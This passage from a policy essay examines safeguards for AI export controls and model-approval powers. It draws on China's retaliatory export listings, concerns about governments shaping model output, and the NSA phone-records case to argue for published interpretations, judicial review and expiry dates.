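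*Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) finds that members are more likely to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they have seen few violations by others, so early behaviour could matter a great deal in an AI agreement. An open society has one advantage here, because journalists, courts and whistleblowers give outsiders more chances to discover a breach. I would give this more weight than any general tendency of democracies to be honest, since they keep plenty of secrets too.

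### Turning controls on critics and rivals

China already uses export controls to punish foreign opponents. In July 2026 it barred exports of goods with military uses to 14 organisations in the EU, a day after the EU sanctioned 14 companies in mainland China and Hong Kong. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026) lists a Polish university among the targets. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* reports that China had listed ten American organisations a month earlier, after Washington expanded its list of Chinese military companies. When a government uses the same power for safety and for retaliation, others have less reason to believe its claims that a particular export is dangerous.

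The domestic risk is that a government will use its power to approve AI models to control what they write. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, says that China's algorithm registry at first required only light registration after launch, but that regulators later withheld approval until a model's political output satisfied them. Loesel, who works for a free-market research organisation, fears that an American government could likewise start by checking whether a model helps hackers and later question why its answers conflict with federal policy.

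Loesel goes too far in calling this outcome inevitable, because American companies can go to court and elections can change the government. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that the temptation exists. OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 reluctantly, which showed that voluntary testing, Loesel's preferred alternative, is not a complete solution.

The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records shows how safeguards can fail and later recover. From 2006, a court that met in secret allowed the agency to collect the records in bulk under a law about business records. The public learned of this only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. A federal oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. Because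 the law was about to expire, Congress had to vote, and it ended the bulk collection.

The statute's limits did not help while officials interpreted them in secret. A law on dangerous AI capabilities would therefore need to define what it covers and require officials to publish how they interpret it. They could keep the details of an exploit secret and still disclose how many models they had restricted, for how long and on what legal basis. The law could also allow officials to use a register of large compute customers only to enforce the controls, and set a date by which they must delete the data.

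Judicial review would need strengthening in both countries. The 2018 law behind most US export controls exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency, so companies have to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Under China's 2020 Export Control Law, a company that cannot get a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final. If an American emergency order relies on classified evidence, a judge could examine that evidence in private.

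Expiry dates make officials justify a restriction again when the danger may have changed. This suits AI because capabilities that are rare today may be common in a year. But expiry dates are only useful if somebody independent can refuse a renewal. A legislature that renews emergency powers without reading the evidence provides little protection, and in a centralised state the leaders who wrote the restriction would normally decide whether to extend it.
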